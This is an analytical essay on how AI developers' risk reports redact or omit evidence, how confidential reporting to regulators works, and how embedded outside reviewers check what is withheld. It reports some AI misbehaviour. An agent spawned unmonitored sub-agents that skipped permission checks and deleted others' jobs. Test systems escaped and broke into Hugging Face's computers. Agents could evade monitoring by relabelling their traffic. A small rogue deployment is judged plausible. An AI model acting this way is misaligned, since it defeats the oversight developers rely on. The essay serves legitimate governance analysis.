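Readers can miss information when a report doesn't mark what it leaves out. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Their answers were the company's main evidence that the system could not automate research. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the system met the threshold. It had disclosed elsewhere that five of them had at first answered otherwise, with three calling it likely and two calling it already possible, and that all five had changed their answers after follow-up conversations.

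In private correspondence, METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had concluded that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted that as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary, which said that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. METR classified the miscount as a significant issue, but dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. It still recommended that people read the original version.

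METR also obtained the survey questions, which were a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 49% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. Anthropic's title for the survey referred to the capability level at issue, and its label for the table containing the key question described abilities "that we don't expect to see". Even a unanimous result from such a survey would be weak evidence that the risk is very low. Readers could not have discovered these problems from the published summary, where no redaction mark showed that the questions had been left out.

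METR still accepted the conclusion, mainly because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the system for months without credible reports that it was automating a risky field of research. Without that evidence, METR would probably have asked Anthropic for much more. Outsiders have far less evidence of their own about an AI system that stays inside the company, so evidence omitted from a report is harder to replace. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one such system, Model 2, which it had no plans to release.

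Every report omits most of what its writers know, and there is too much to list. But omission is easier for a developer than redaction. A developer has to mark and justify a redaction, and a reviewer may criticise it in public. Leaving the evidence out of the first draft avoids all of this. METR's account does not suggest that Anthropic tried to exploit this difference, and the company did hand over the survey questions. Still, the incentive exists, and it grows as reviewers become stricter about redactions.

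A partial remedy is to announce the omission. In the pilot report, Anthropic wrote that it had given METR additional documents on why Opus 4 fell below a certain capability threshold, and that it was not including them. Readers can tell from this, as from a redaction mark, that the evidence exists, which claim it supports and who has seen it. In the February report, Anthropic could likewise have stated beside the survey result that it was withholding the questions and the follow-up conversations. Publishing the questions would have been better, because it is hard to see how an attacker or a rival could use them.

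### An incident redacted in full

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 contains the most contentious redaction so far. The company had given an instance of Claude access to Anthropic's internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude called the section under review candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that Claude judged among the most informative about whether the company's AI systems are misaligned. Claude wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence" and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

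Anthropic published this objection and called Claude's criticisms fair, but still left the incident out. It said that with more time, two of the other criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail.

Claude spent 24 minutes on the review and opened it by acknowledging the awkwardness of a Claude system reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude systems. That conflict of interest is more of a reason to discount Claude's praise than its complaint that Anthropic was hiding too much. Claude may have underestimated the danger of publishing, which is hard to judge from internal messages. But its objection was modest, since it accepted that some details should stay private and disputed only the decision to publish nothing.

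The rest of the report makes that claim more plausible, because in it Anthropic described other incidents without revealing much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), recounts one in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers that held very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which ran unmonitored and without the usual permission checks. The company noticed only because the agent deleted a lot of other people's jobs, apparently by accident. A reader learns what went wrong, how Anthropic found out, and that its monitoring had a gap, but not how to exploit that gap. Anthropic could at least have said in a similar paragraph about the redacted incident whether the AI system acted against instructions and whether monitoring caught it.

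Anthropic also admitted to running its contractors' conversations without biological-weapons filters for eleven months. A company willing to publish that probably didn't redact the other incident merely to avoid embarrassment. Still, the redacted information very likely matters. It concerns alignment, the subject of its section, and the one published opinion on its importance rates it highly. Mowshowitz took the report as modestly good news provided the redacted incidents "don't change things much", which the public cannot check.

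At least one outside group has presumably read about the incident. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review and did neither. METR had a firmer arrangement when it reviewed the research section of the August report in November. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had cut anything from the review and whether any finding depended significantly on what it cut. METR therefore no longer needs Anthropic's goodwill to warn the public that a redaction is material.

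### How readers can recover a hidden number

Readers may be able to work out a redacted figure from the figures left in a risk model. Anthropic has largely avoided this problem by using verbal ratings. It explained in the pilot report that it did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise probability. A developer that publishes numbers, as many critics want, will face this problem.

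In the invented example from earlier, attackers make 2 attempts a year, and with AI help they pass the three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. The total is 0.02 successes a year. Suppose the developer redacts the 0.4, because it shows how much an AI system helps with the second step, and publishes everything else. Any reader can divide the total by the other inputs:

0.02 / (2 × 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.4

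The redaction has hidden nothing, and the mark has told attackers which number was worth calculating.

The developer could instead publish the total as a range. If the range is 0.01 to 0.03, the same division gives a hidden probability between 0.2 and 0.6. This works only if readers cannot guess how the developer chose the range. If they suspect that it runs 0.01 either side of the real estimate, they will take the midpoint and arrive at 0.4 again.

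The blurring deprives honest readers of useful information. Without AI help, the second step had a probability of 0.2, so given the published range, the AI system could make no difference or could triple the attackers' chances. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.015 successes a year, as in the earlier example, readers can no longer tell whether the developer has exceeded it.

Another option is to hide two inputs. If the developer also redacts the 0.05, readers can work out only that the two hidden probabilities multiply to 0.02. The pair could be 0.4 and 0.05, 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.8 and 0.025. Similarly, when statistical offices withhold one company's figure from a table, they also withhold a second figure so that nobody can find the first by subtraction. The protection lasts until somebody finds one of the two numbers elsewhere. For example, an outside expert who independently estimates the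 third step at 0.05 can divide 0.02 by it to recover the second.

### Successive versions and sensitivity tables

A developer that publishes only totals still reveals information each time it updates them. Suppose it reports a total of 0.02 in spring and 0.01 in autumn, and explains that the only change was a new filter affecting the second step. Readers can work out that the filter halves an attacker's chance of success at that step, even though they have seen none of the inputs. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, so such comparisons would soon accumulate.

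Outside reviews can reveal information that a developer's report leaves out. METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the Opus 4.6 report, with a list of the objections that Anthropic's revisions had resolved. The list helps readers see whether outside criticism changed the report, and roughly where the text changed. Some facts appear only in METR's review, such as that Anthropic's scan for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Anyone deciding what to redact therefore has to consider all the published documents together, including those the developer did not write.

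A sensitivity table is riskier than it looks. Analysts use one to show how far the total moves when a single input changes, which helps critics find the assumptions that matter. Imagine that the developer hides every input but includes this line: if the second probability were 0.1 higher, the total would rise from 0.02 to 0.025. The total is the second probability multiplied by some fixed number, and the line reveals that number, because a rise of 0.1 added 0.005:

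0.005 / 0.1 = 0.05

0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4

One line of the table exposes the input by itself. The developer could instead express the changes as percentages, so that a 10% rise in the second probability raises the total by 10%. This doesn't reveal the input, but it tells critics nothing useful, because the same is true of every input when a model simply multiplies them. A table showing the total at the lowest and highest plausible values of each input would be much more useful to critics. But if the total runs from 0.004 to 0.04 as the third input varies, readers can tell that the experts disagree tenfold about that step.

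### Merging steps and rounding

A developer can avoid some of these leaks by publishing a coarser risk model. For example, the developer might merge the second and third steps into one, with a probability of 0.01 without AI help and 0.02 with it. Readers can still reproduce both totals and see that AI doubles the risk, but they can't see which of the two merged steps AI makes easier, so attackers do not learn where to use it.

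Merging the steps also makes the estimate harder to criticize. A specialist in the third step might think that 0.05 is far too low, but cannot object to it when it is published only as part of a combined probability. The merged number hides the fact that the experts disagree only about the third step, and it is harder to match with a test of an AI system. Outsiders also cannot check whether the developer estimated the third probability for attackers who had already passed the second step, as the multiplication requires.

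Rounding to the nearest power of ten hides the doubling, because the totals with and without AI help both become 0.01. Rounding to one significant figure gives 0.01 without AI help and 0.02 with it, so the doubling is still visible, and a reader who knows the other inputs can place the hidden probability between 0.3 and 0.5. An attacker mainly wants to know that an AI system makes the second step considerably easier, so the lost precision would hardly matter to them, but it would hinder a critic who was trying to decide whether the evidence supports 0.4 or only 0.3.

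## Reporting to regulators in confidence

A developer could publish a less detailed version of its risk model and give the full version to a regulator. In the invented example, the public would learn that AI doubles the risk, while officials would also learn which step AI makes easier and could ask for the evidence.

California, New York and the European Union have adopted some form of confidential reporting, and Congress is considering more. The rules let developers withhold similar information from the public, but they differ greatly in how much the regulator receives.

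### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers that train an AI system with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new system, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

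SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It sets no probability at which a risk becomes material, and developers don't have to publish one.

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the redacted text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to anyone.

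The redaction rule does not cover omissions. SB 53 requires only a summary of each assessment, so a developer can leave out every input to its risk model without redacting anything, and then it has no redactions to justify. Two other provisions partly guard against this. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Employees responsible for managing these risks, who might well know what a summary left out, can also report violations to the state attorney general, even if their contracts forbid it.

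Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. Large developers must also send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI systems, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. For the risks of releasing a system to the public, the law entitles the office only to the assessment that the public gets.

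The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control of an AI system counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception can count without injury, but only if the system uses it outside a test to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public cannot tell whether the incident that Anthropic redacted in full in August met that standard.

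SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the internal-use assessments from disclosure under the California Public Records Act. The state constitution requires lawmakers to justify such an exemption. According to the full text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they found that details in the reports could endanger people or hamper the handling of an incident if they became public. They did not mention trade secrets, though the exemption protects those too.

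The office must review the incident reports and, from January 2027, send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised annual account of them. Only staff with a specific need to know may see the internal-use summaries, and SB 53 does not require anyone to review them, reply to them or tell the Legislature, the governor or the public what they show overall. The state has therefore not yet had to give an official account of how confidential reporting is working, and the account due in 2027 need not cover risk models.

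### New York

New York's version will apply from 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk explains that Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments in March.

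The New York and California laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, developers may redact these documents but must justify the redactions and keep records. They must also send quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Both states exempt such summaries from their freedom of information laws.

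The differences give New York's office somewhat more freedom. California officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security before they pass incident reports to other parts of government. New York officials may choose whether to consider these risks, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. From 2028 the New York office must also publish an annual report, which can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of advanced AI systems. The office could use the report to disclose, for instance, that developers' estimates of the same internal risk differ widely. Davis Polk adds that the office will learn of incidents within 72 hours and that the law includes a power to make rules, which the state could use to specify what a summary must contain.

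### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A developer can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, and the part that matters here is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such systems, a document called a Model Report by the time they put a system on the EU market. They may redact it only where national security laws require them to, so a trade secret is no excuse. (An American company might still have to withhold whatever US law classifies.)

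A Model Report must contain the results of the developer's risk modelling, its risk estimates, and the assumptions about how people will use the system. It must include all relevant test results, an explanation of how the developer ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let officials interpret the results for themselves. The developer must also describe its safeguards and their limitations.

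Parts of what developers report to regulators would be very useful to rivals. Developers must outline the techniques they intend to use to improve the system over the next six months. They must also report developments such as a new architecture that makes AI systems materially more efficient, if it changes the risks. Companies cite commercial reasons for redacting details like these.

The public receives far less. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They need not publish one for a system that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and unlike SB 53, the Code does not require them to describe or justify what they remove. The European public is therefore entitled to less explanation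 than the Californian public, even though European officials see much more than Californian ones. A company that operates in both places must follow both sets of rules, so European readers can still consult the documents it publishes for California.

The Code places everything developers submit under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Article 78 is not a blanket exemption like California's. The EU's general regulation on access to documents lets institutions withhold documents to protect commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A journalist who requested a Model Report could therefore argue for its release, but would probably lose.

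### Bills before Congress

Three federal bills pending in early December 2026 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous AI systems, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as drafted in July, would close the largest gap in SB 53 by requiring a developer that redacted a published document to send the full text to an Under Secretary of Commerce. The permitted reasons for redaction are close to California's, but a developer could also redact to protect its "risk-prevention mechanisms", meaning its safeguards. Developers would also send the Under Secretary summaries of internal-use risk every quarter, or on another schedule if the Under Secretary agreed. A developer that released a system under security-related confidentiality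 obligations could postpone its public report if it sent the report to the Under Secretary first.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them at least every six months. The assessor would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The developer would then publish a redacted copy. It could move sensitive material to a confidential annex, but it would have to describe and justify "any redactions or omitted material". That wording extends the duty to at least some omissions, which SB 53 does not cover.

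The bill would also let the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general request a review of any redaction in these assessments that they thought too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether the redaction met the legal standard. A developer that failed to publish a properly redacted copy could be fined up to $1 million a day. Members of the public, who would see only the redacted copy, could not request a review.

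The July text exempts the outside assessments and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public-records law. It does not exempt the quarterly summaries or the unredacted copies of developers' own reports, which a different part of the bill covers. The government could apparently withhold those only under the Act's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. The draft is inconsistent about a separate annual audit. One provision gives officials access to a redacted version, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions.

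The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, so these details may change. The other two bills would give the government more direct access to the evidence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced system, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising the Trump administration's current approach. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see evidence that never reached any report. Its sponsors had set out their plans in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

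### Proposals for a confidential annex

None of the state laws specifies in much detail what a summary of internal-use risk should contain. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a single template intended to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. It covers misbehaviour by AI systems and threats from insiders, such as an employee who steals a system or uses it to plan an attack. For each, the developer should report evidence on means, motive and opportunity.

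Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insiders in a separate annex for the regulator alone, and they consider the material on AI misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary. To show that an employee could not steal a system, the developer has to describe who has access, how it vets them and what its monitoring would catch, and a dishonest employee could use all of this. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into their computers.

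That division is a little too simple. The evidence on AI misbehaviour also includes information about monitoring and permissions, and later AI systems may train on whatever the developer publishes. The proposal partly addresses this by advising developers to consider what a misbehaving AI system could learn from a report when deciding on redactions. A better rule might be to put any description of how to evade a safeguard in the annex, whether the likely reader is a person or an AI system.

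Two other recommendations would improve on current law. Developers would have to explain why they had left out any of the listed kinds of evidence, since readers otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap in the assessment. They would also send a full update within 14 days if a change significantly undermined their earlier argument that internal use was safe. Quarterly reports can be too slow. Anthropic, for example, used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a system with advanced hacking abilities, internally for about six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

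Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a high-level public report and a fuller private one for regulators or trusted evaluators. They consider each kind of information separately. For example, the share of computing power that a developer devotes to its internal systems can indicate how quickly it is automating AI research, but publishing a sudden rise could lead rivals to speed up their own automation. They suggest publishing a normalised or summary figure where possible and sending the rest to regulators. They would also disclose more about how a developer trains its systems to behave well than about the monitors that catch misconduct, because details of the monitors could expose weaknesses.

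One of their four priorities for disclosure is the proportion of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. This seems an excellent candidate for publication because it would show how much the developer relies on AI systems to build their successors, and an attacker could probably do little with the percentage alone.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may be unable to verify such reports without access to the systems, so a developer could understate its risks. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, partly because the safety frameworks that companies must publish create a record that others can check later. This reasoning applies less to the private report, because outsiders who learned of a problem years later could not compare it with a summary they had never seen.

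### Can the public rely on the regulator?

Telling a regulator everything has advantages that even a lightly redacted publication lacks. A regulator that receives risk models from several developers can compare them step by step. Suppose one developer puts the second step of the invented pathway at 0.4 and another puts it at 0.2, for AI systems of similar ability. Officials could ask both for their evidence without revealing to attackers which step was in dispute. They could also warn the companies or hospitals that would have to respond to an attack.

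Developers may also be more candid in private. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices closely, because it would have to reveal what it found. A confidential report reduces that fear, although a company might still worry about how the regulator would respond.

These benefits depend on the regulator having enough experts. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but wanted its safety unit expanded to 100 people. They also warned that, because of constant deadlines, nobody there had the job of following frontier AI developments. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem with a proposed federal approval requirement, which would bind developers only in proportion to the capacity of CAISI, the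 government centre that would run it. METR found the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey by obtaining the questions and studying the answers. An official with a short quarterly summary and little technical help would probably have missed them.

Regulators with the expertise to read a risk model critically may not be independent of the companies they oversee. The drafters cited Britain's AI Security Institute as an example to follow because it had hired specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of them may have friends at their former companies or hope to return to them. The government also has its own interests. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude the federal government's lawful activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not report on a pathway that involves such activity. Outsiders would be more likely than officials to object to that exclusion.

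Confidential reports could also leak. A regulator's files could contain the threat pathways, safeguards and research plans of every large developer, which would make them more valuable to a thief than any single company's files. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and internal-use summaries. This would guard against a negligent federal regulator, but it would also create more copies, which each additional office would have to keep safe.

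Even an expert and honest regulator may be unable to act on what it reads. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a release or order a developer to reduce a risk. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework or misleading the public, but the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top category. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of an AI system that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

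The public can look up a regulator's legal powers but can't easily see how well the regulator uses them. If officials receive a risk model and nothing happens, they may have checked it and agreed, lacked the staff to read it, or objected but been unable to act. A regulator could resolve much of this uncertainty by announcing which assessments it had reviewed, whether it accepted their conclusions, and how many redactions it had rejected. These disclosures wouldn't help an attacker, but SB 53 doesn't require them for risk assessments.

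Confidential records are more useful after an accident. Investigators could compare what a developer told the public with the unredacted text that SB 53 requires it to keep, if they asked within five years. This may deter some dishonesty, but it is a poor substitute for catching an error before it causes harm.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Confidential disclosure worked fairly well in a recent case, though the case involved a discovery rather than a risk model. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI systems. The companies told the US government before they published the statement. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods.

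The public could compare the companies' claims with a government agency's assessment. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. The agency agreed with the companies that there was no immediate threat to the public. People could also respond without knowing the methods, by moving to newer encryption standards that the companies say are unaffected. The day before the joint statement, Hashim and colleagues reported that the US National Security Agency had called for immediate action on the upgrade.

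The secrecy still left people guessing which systems were at risk, because the companies named no algorithms. Bloomingbit reported in December that Bitcoin's price had fallen sharply. It also reported that, according to the Financial Times, the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

A regulator would find it harder to vouch for a risk estimate in this way. Specialists who know the method can test whether an attack on a cipher works, and should all get the same answer. Specialists given a developer's complete risk model could check the arithmetic and read the evidence, yet still disagree tenfold about the chance of success at one step. The public would therefore learn much less from a bare announcement that the government had confirmed a "low" risk than it did from Britain's confirmation. It would also need to know which assumptions the officials had accepted,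 and why.

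## How outsiders can check evidence the public cannot read

An external reviewer is an organisation outside the developer that reads withheld evidence and publishes its own judgment. It can tell the public what a regulator's brief confirmation leaves out, such as which assumptions the reviewer accepted and which it doubted. How much it can say depends on its agreement with the developer, and those agreements changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. After AI systems that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access like an employee's.

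### What reviewers see

In most outside testing, reviewers still send questions to an AI system over the internet and study its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for putting reviewers inside the developer's offices, where they could use its computer systems, question its staff and read its internal documents. They could then check each source against the other two.

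METR tried this first, in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an agent could escape monitoring altogether by changing one setting to relabel its traffic. A reviewer who only read a description of the monitoring would probably have missed this.

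On-site access alone is not enough, though. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the AI system involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

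On 15 October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement with METR. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) repeats the company's two usual reasons for not publishing everything, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and offers METR employee-like access instead. Six METR staff now have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

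OpenAI followed a month later with agreements for narrower projects, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding success at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to examine some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI systems, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the Goodfire project looks a lot like contract work.

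None of this amounts to the access an employee has, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says so about its own project. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. When approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

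Von Arx's complaint is serious because conversations are a good way to find evidence that documents omit. An engineer may mention over lunch that a test never worked properly, which nobody chose to write down. But Charnock and colleagues warn that staff might say less with a reviewer in the room, or move awkward discussions elsewhere. As a partial remedy for gaps in access, Transluce will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

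### Vetoes, redactions and delays

A developer with a veto can block a review entirely. One with a right to redact can only remove passages, and one with a right to delay can only postpone publication.

On 20 October, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had a veto over the review, under terms that Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to before the new arrangement began. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic's comments led them to make some minor edits and improve a point of method, but did not lead them to change any conclusions.

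A developer's power to veto publication can make reviews less informative even if the developer never uses it. Suppose that half of all risk estimates are sound, and that a reviewer endorses 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones (all invented figures). If every review is published, an endorsed estimate has an 82% chance of being sound, since sound estimates make up 0.45 of the 0.55 that the reviewer endorses. Suppose instead that the reviewer, fearing a veto, softens half of its critical reviews into endorsements, and the developer blocks none. The reviewer then endorses 95% of the sound estimates and 60% of the unsound ones, and the chance that an endorsed estimate is sound falls to 61%.

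A less timid reviewer would still write the critical reviews, and the developer would veto them. Endorsements would then keep their full value. Readers who knew that a review had taken place but never saw it published could also infer an 89% chance that the estimate was unsound. A veto does the most damage when the developer can also hide the review's existence, because readers then can't make this inference.

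Under the October terms, Anthropic has no veto over the embedded METR team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The terms for METR's November review of the research section were similar.

OpenAI's agreements also let the assessors publish independently, while OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The terms differ between agreements. Transluce has editorial control, but it may not publish any results about AI systems that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This restriction works much like a veto over evidence about the systems the public knows least about, because the public cannot test them.

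The power to delay a report can be the mildest of the three powers or nearly as bad as a veto. If a reviewer finds a hole in a developer's monitoring, a few weeks' delay gives the developer time to close it before attackers read about it. But a review of whether to release an AI system can't affect that decision if it is published a month after the release. A fixed maximum delay would help, as would a rule letting the reviewer announce immediately that a report is finished but not yet published.

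### Telling readers whether the cuts mattered

METR uses what it calls a redaction summary statement to tell readers about cuts. An early example concerned its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Answering a question online, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the AI system's written reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato wrote that none of the cuts had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

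Such a statement does the developer almost no harm, since an attacker cannot use the fact that a cut was unimportant. It is most valuable when it is unwelcome to the developer, so the reviewer needs to secure the right to make it before starting work. Apollo Research and Transluce both negotiated this right with OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

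The statement covers only what mattered to the reviewer. A reader may disagree with METR about how much an extract of an AI system's reasoning shows, and so want to see the extract even though METR's conclusion did not depend on it. METR's four criteria for judging a developer's redactions have the same limitation.

### The private reports behind the Frontier Risk Report

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR separated control over facts from control over conclusions. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal AI systems, including the systems' unedited written reasoning. Each company also shared non-public information on how it used and monitored AI and how fast its systems were improving.

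METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts from its report METR could disclose, and METR used the cleared facts to write the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections and additions in response to their comments.

The report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. A company could keep METR from citing a particular fact to support this conclusion, but could not rewrite the conclusion.

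METR is unusually frank about the weaknesses of the process. A company could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the release of its information. None of the four named companies did, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth began and then left. Companies could also have facts about themselves removed or made anonymous, and METR disclosed these changes only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without a note.

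METR also admits that its need for good working relationships affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is more harmful because it protects the company with the worst safeguards and denies credit to the one with the best.

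A reviewer that depends on a company's permission to do its job has something to lose by annoying that company, even if it takes no payment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR is not paid for this work, though companies supply access and free use of their AI systems. Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI either. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent, but it is hard to see how any evaluator could be fully operationally independent while access remains voluntary.

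### How much a reviewer should publish

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure that the developer and reviewer could choose: nothing, a statement that the review happened, a summary, or a detailed report. Even a bare statement is useful because it lets readers notice when no report follows. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a detailed report at least every quarter, with the findings, the supporting evidence, the main uncertainties and any recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would then publish a plan for responding.

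The developer would have only a narrow right to redact, and the reviewer would say whether any cut was material. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a rule that developers may not cut findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains much the same rule, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

The rule against cutting findings merely because they are unfavourable is sensible but easy to get around, because the evidence for such findings usually includes something confidential, which gives the company another reason to cut it. Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Readers might therefore learn that Apollo found a serious problem without seeing the evidence for it, which makes the finding easy for OpenAI to dispute.

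The rule therefore requires someone who can read the unredacted text and settle disputes about the motives for redactions. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. This is better than leaving the decision to the managers under review, but the committee belongs to the same organisation. A regulator with access to the unredacted text, as in the FRONTIER Act's procedure for challenging redactions, would be more independent.

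Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings. It also gives the company a way to keep a true but awkward remark out of the report. However, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.
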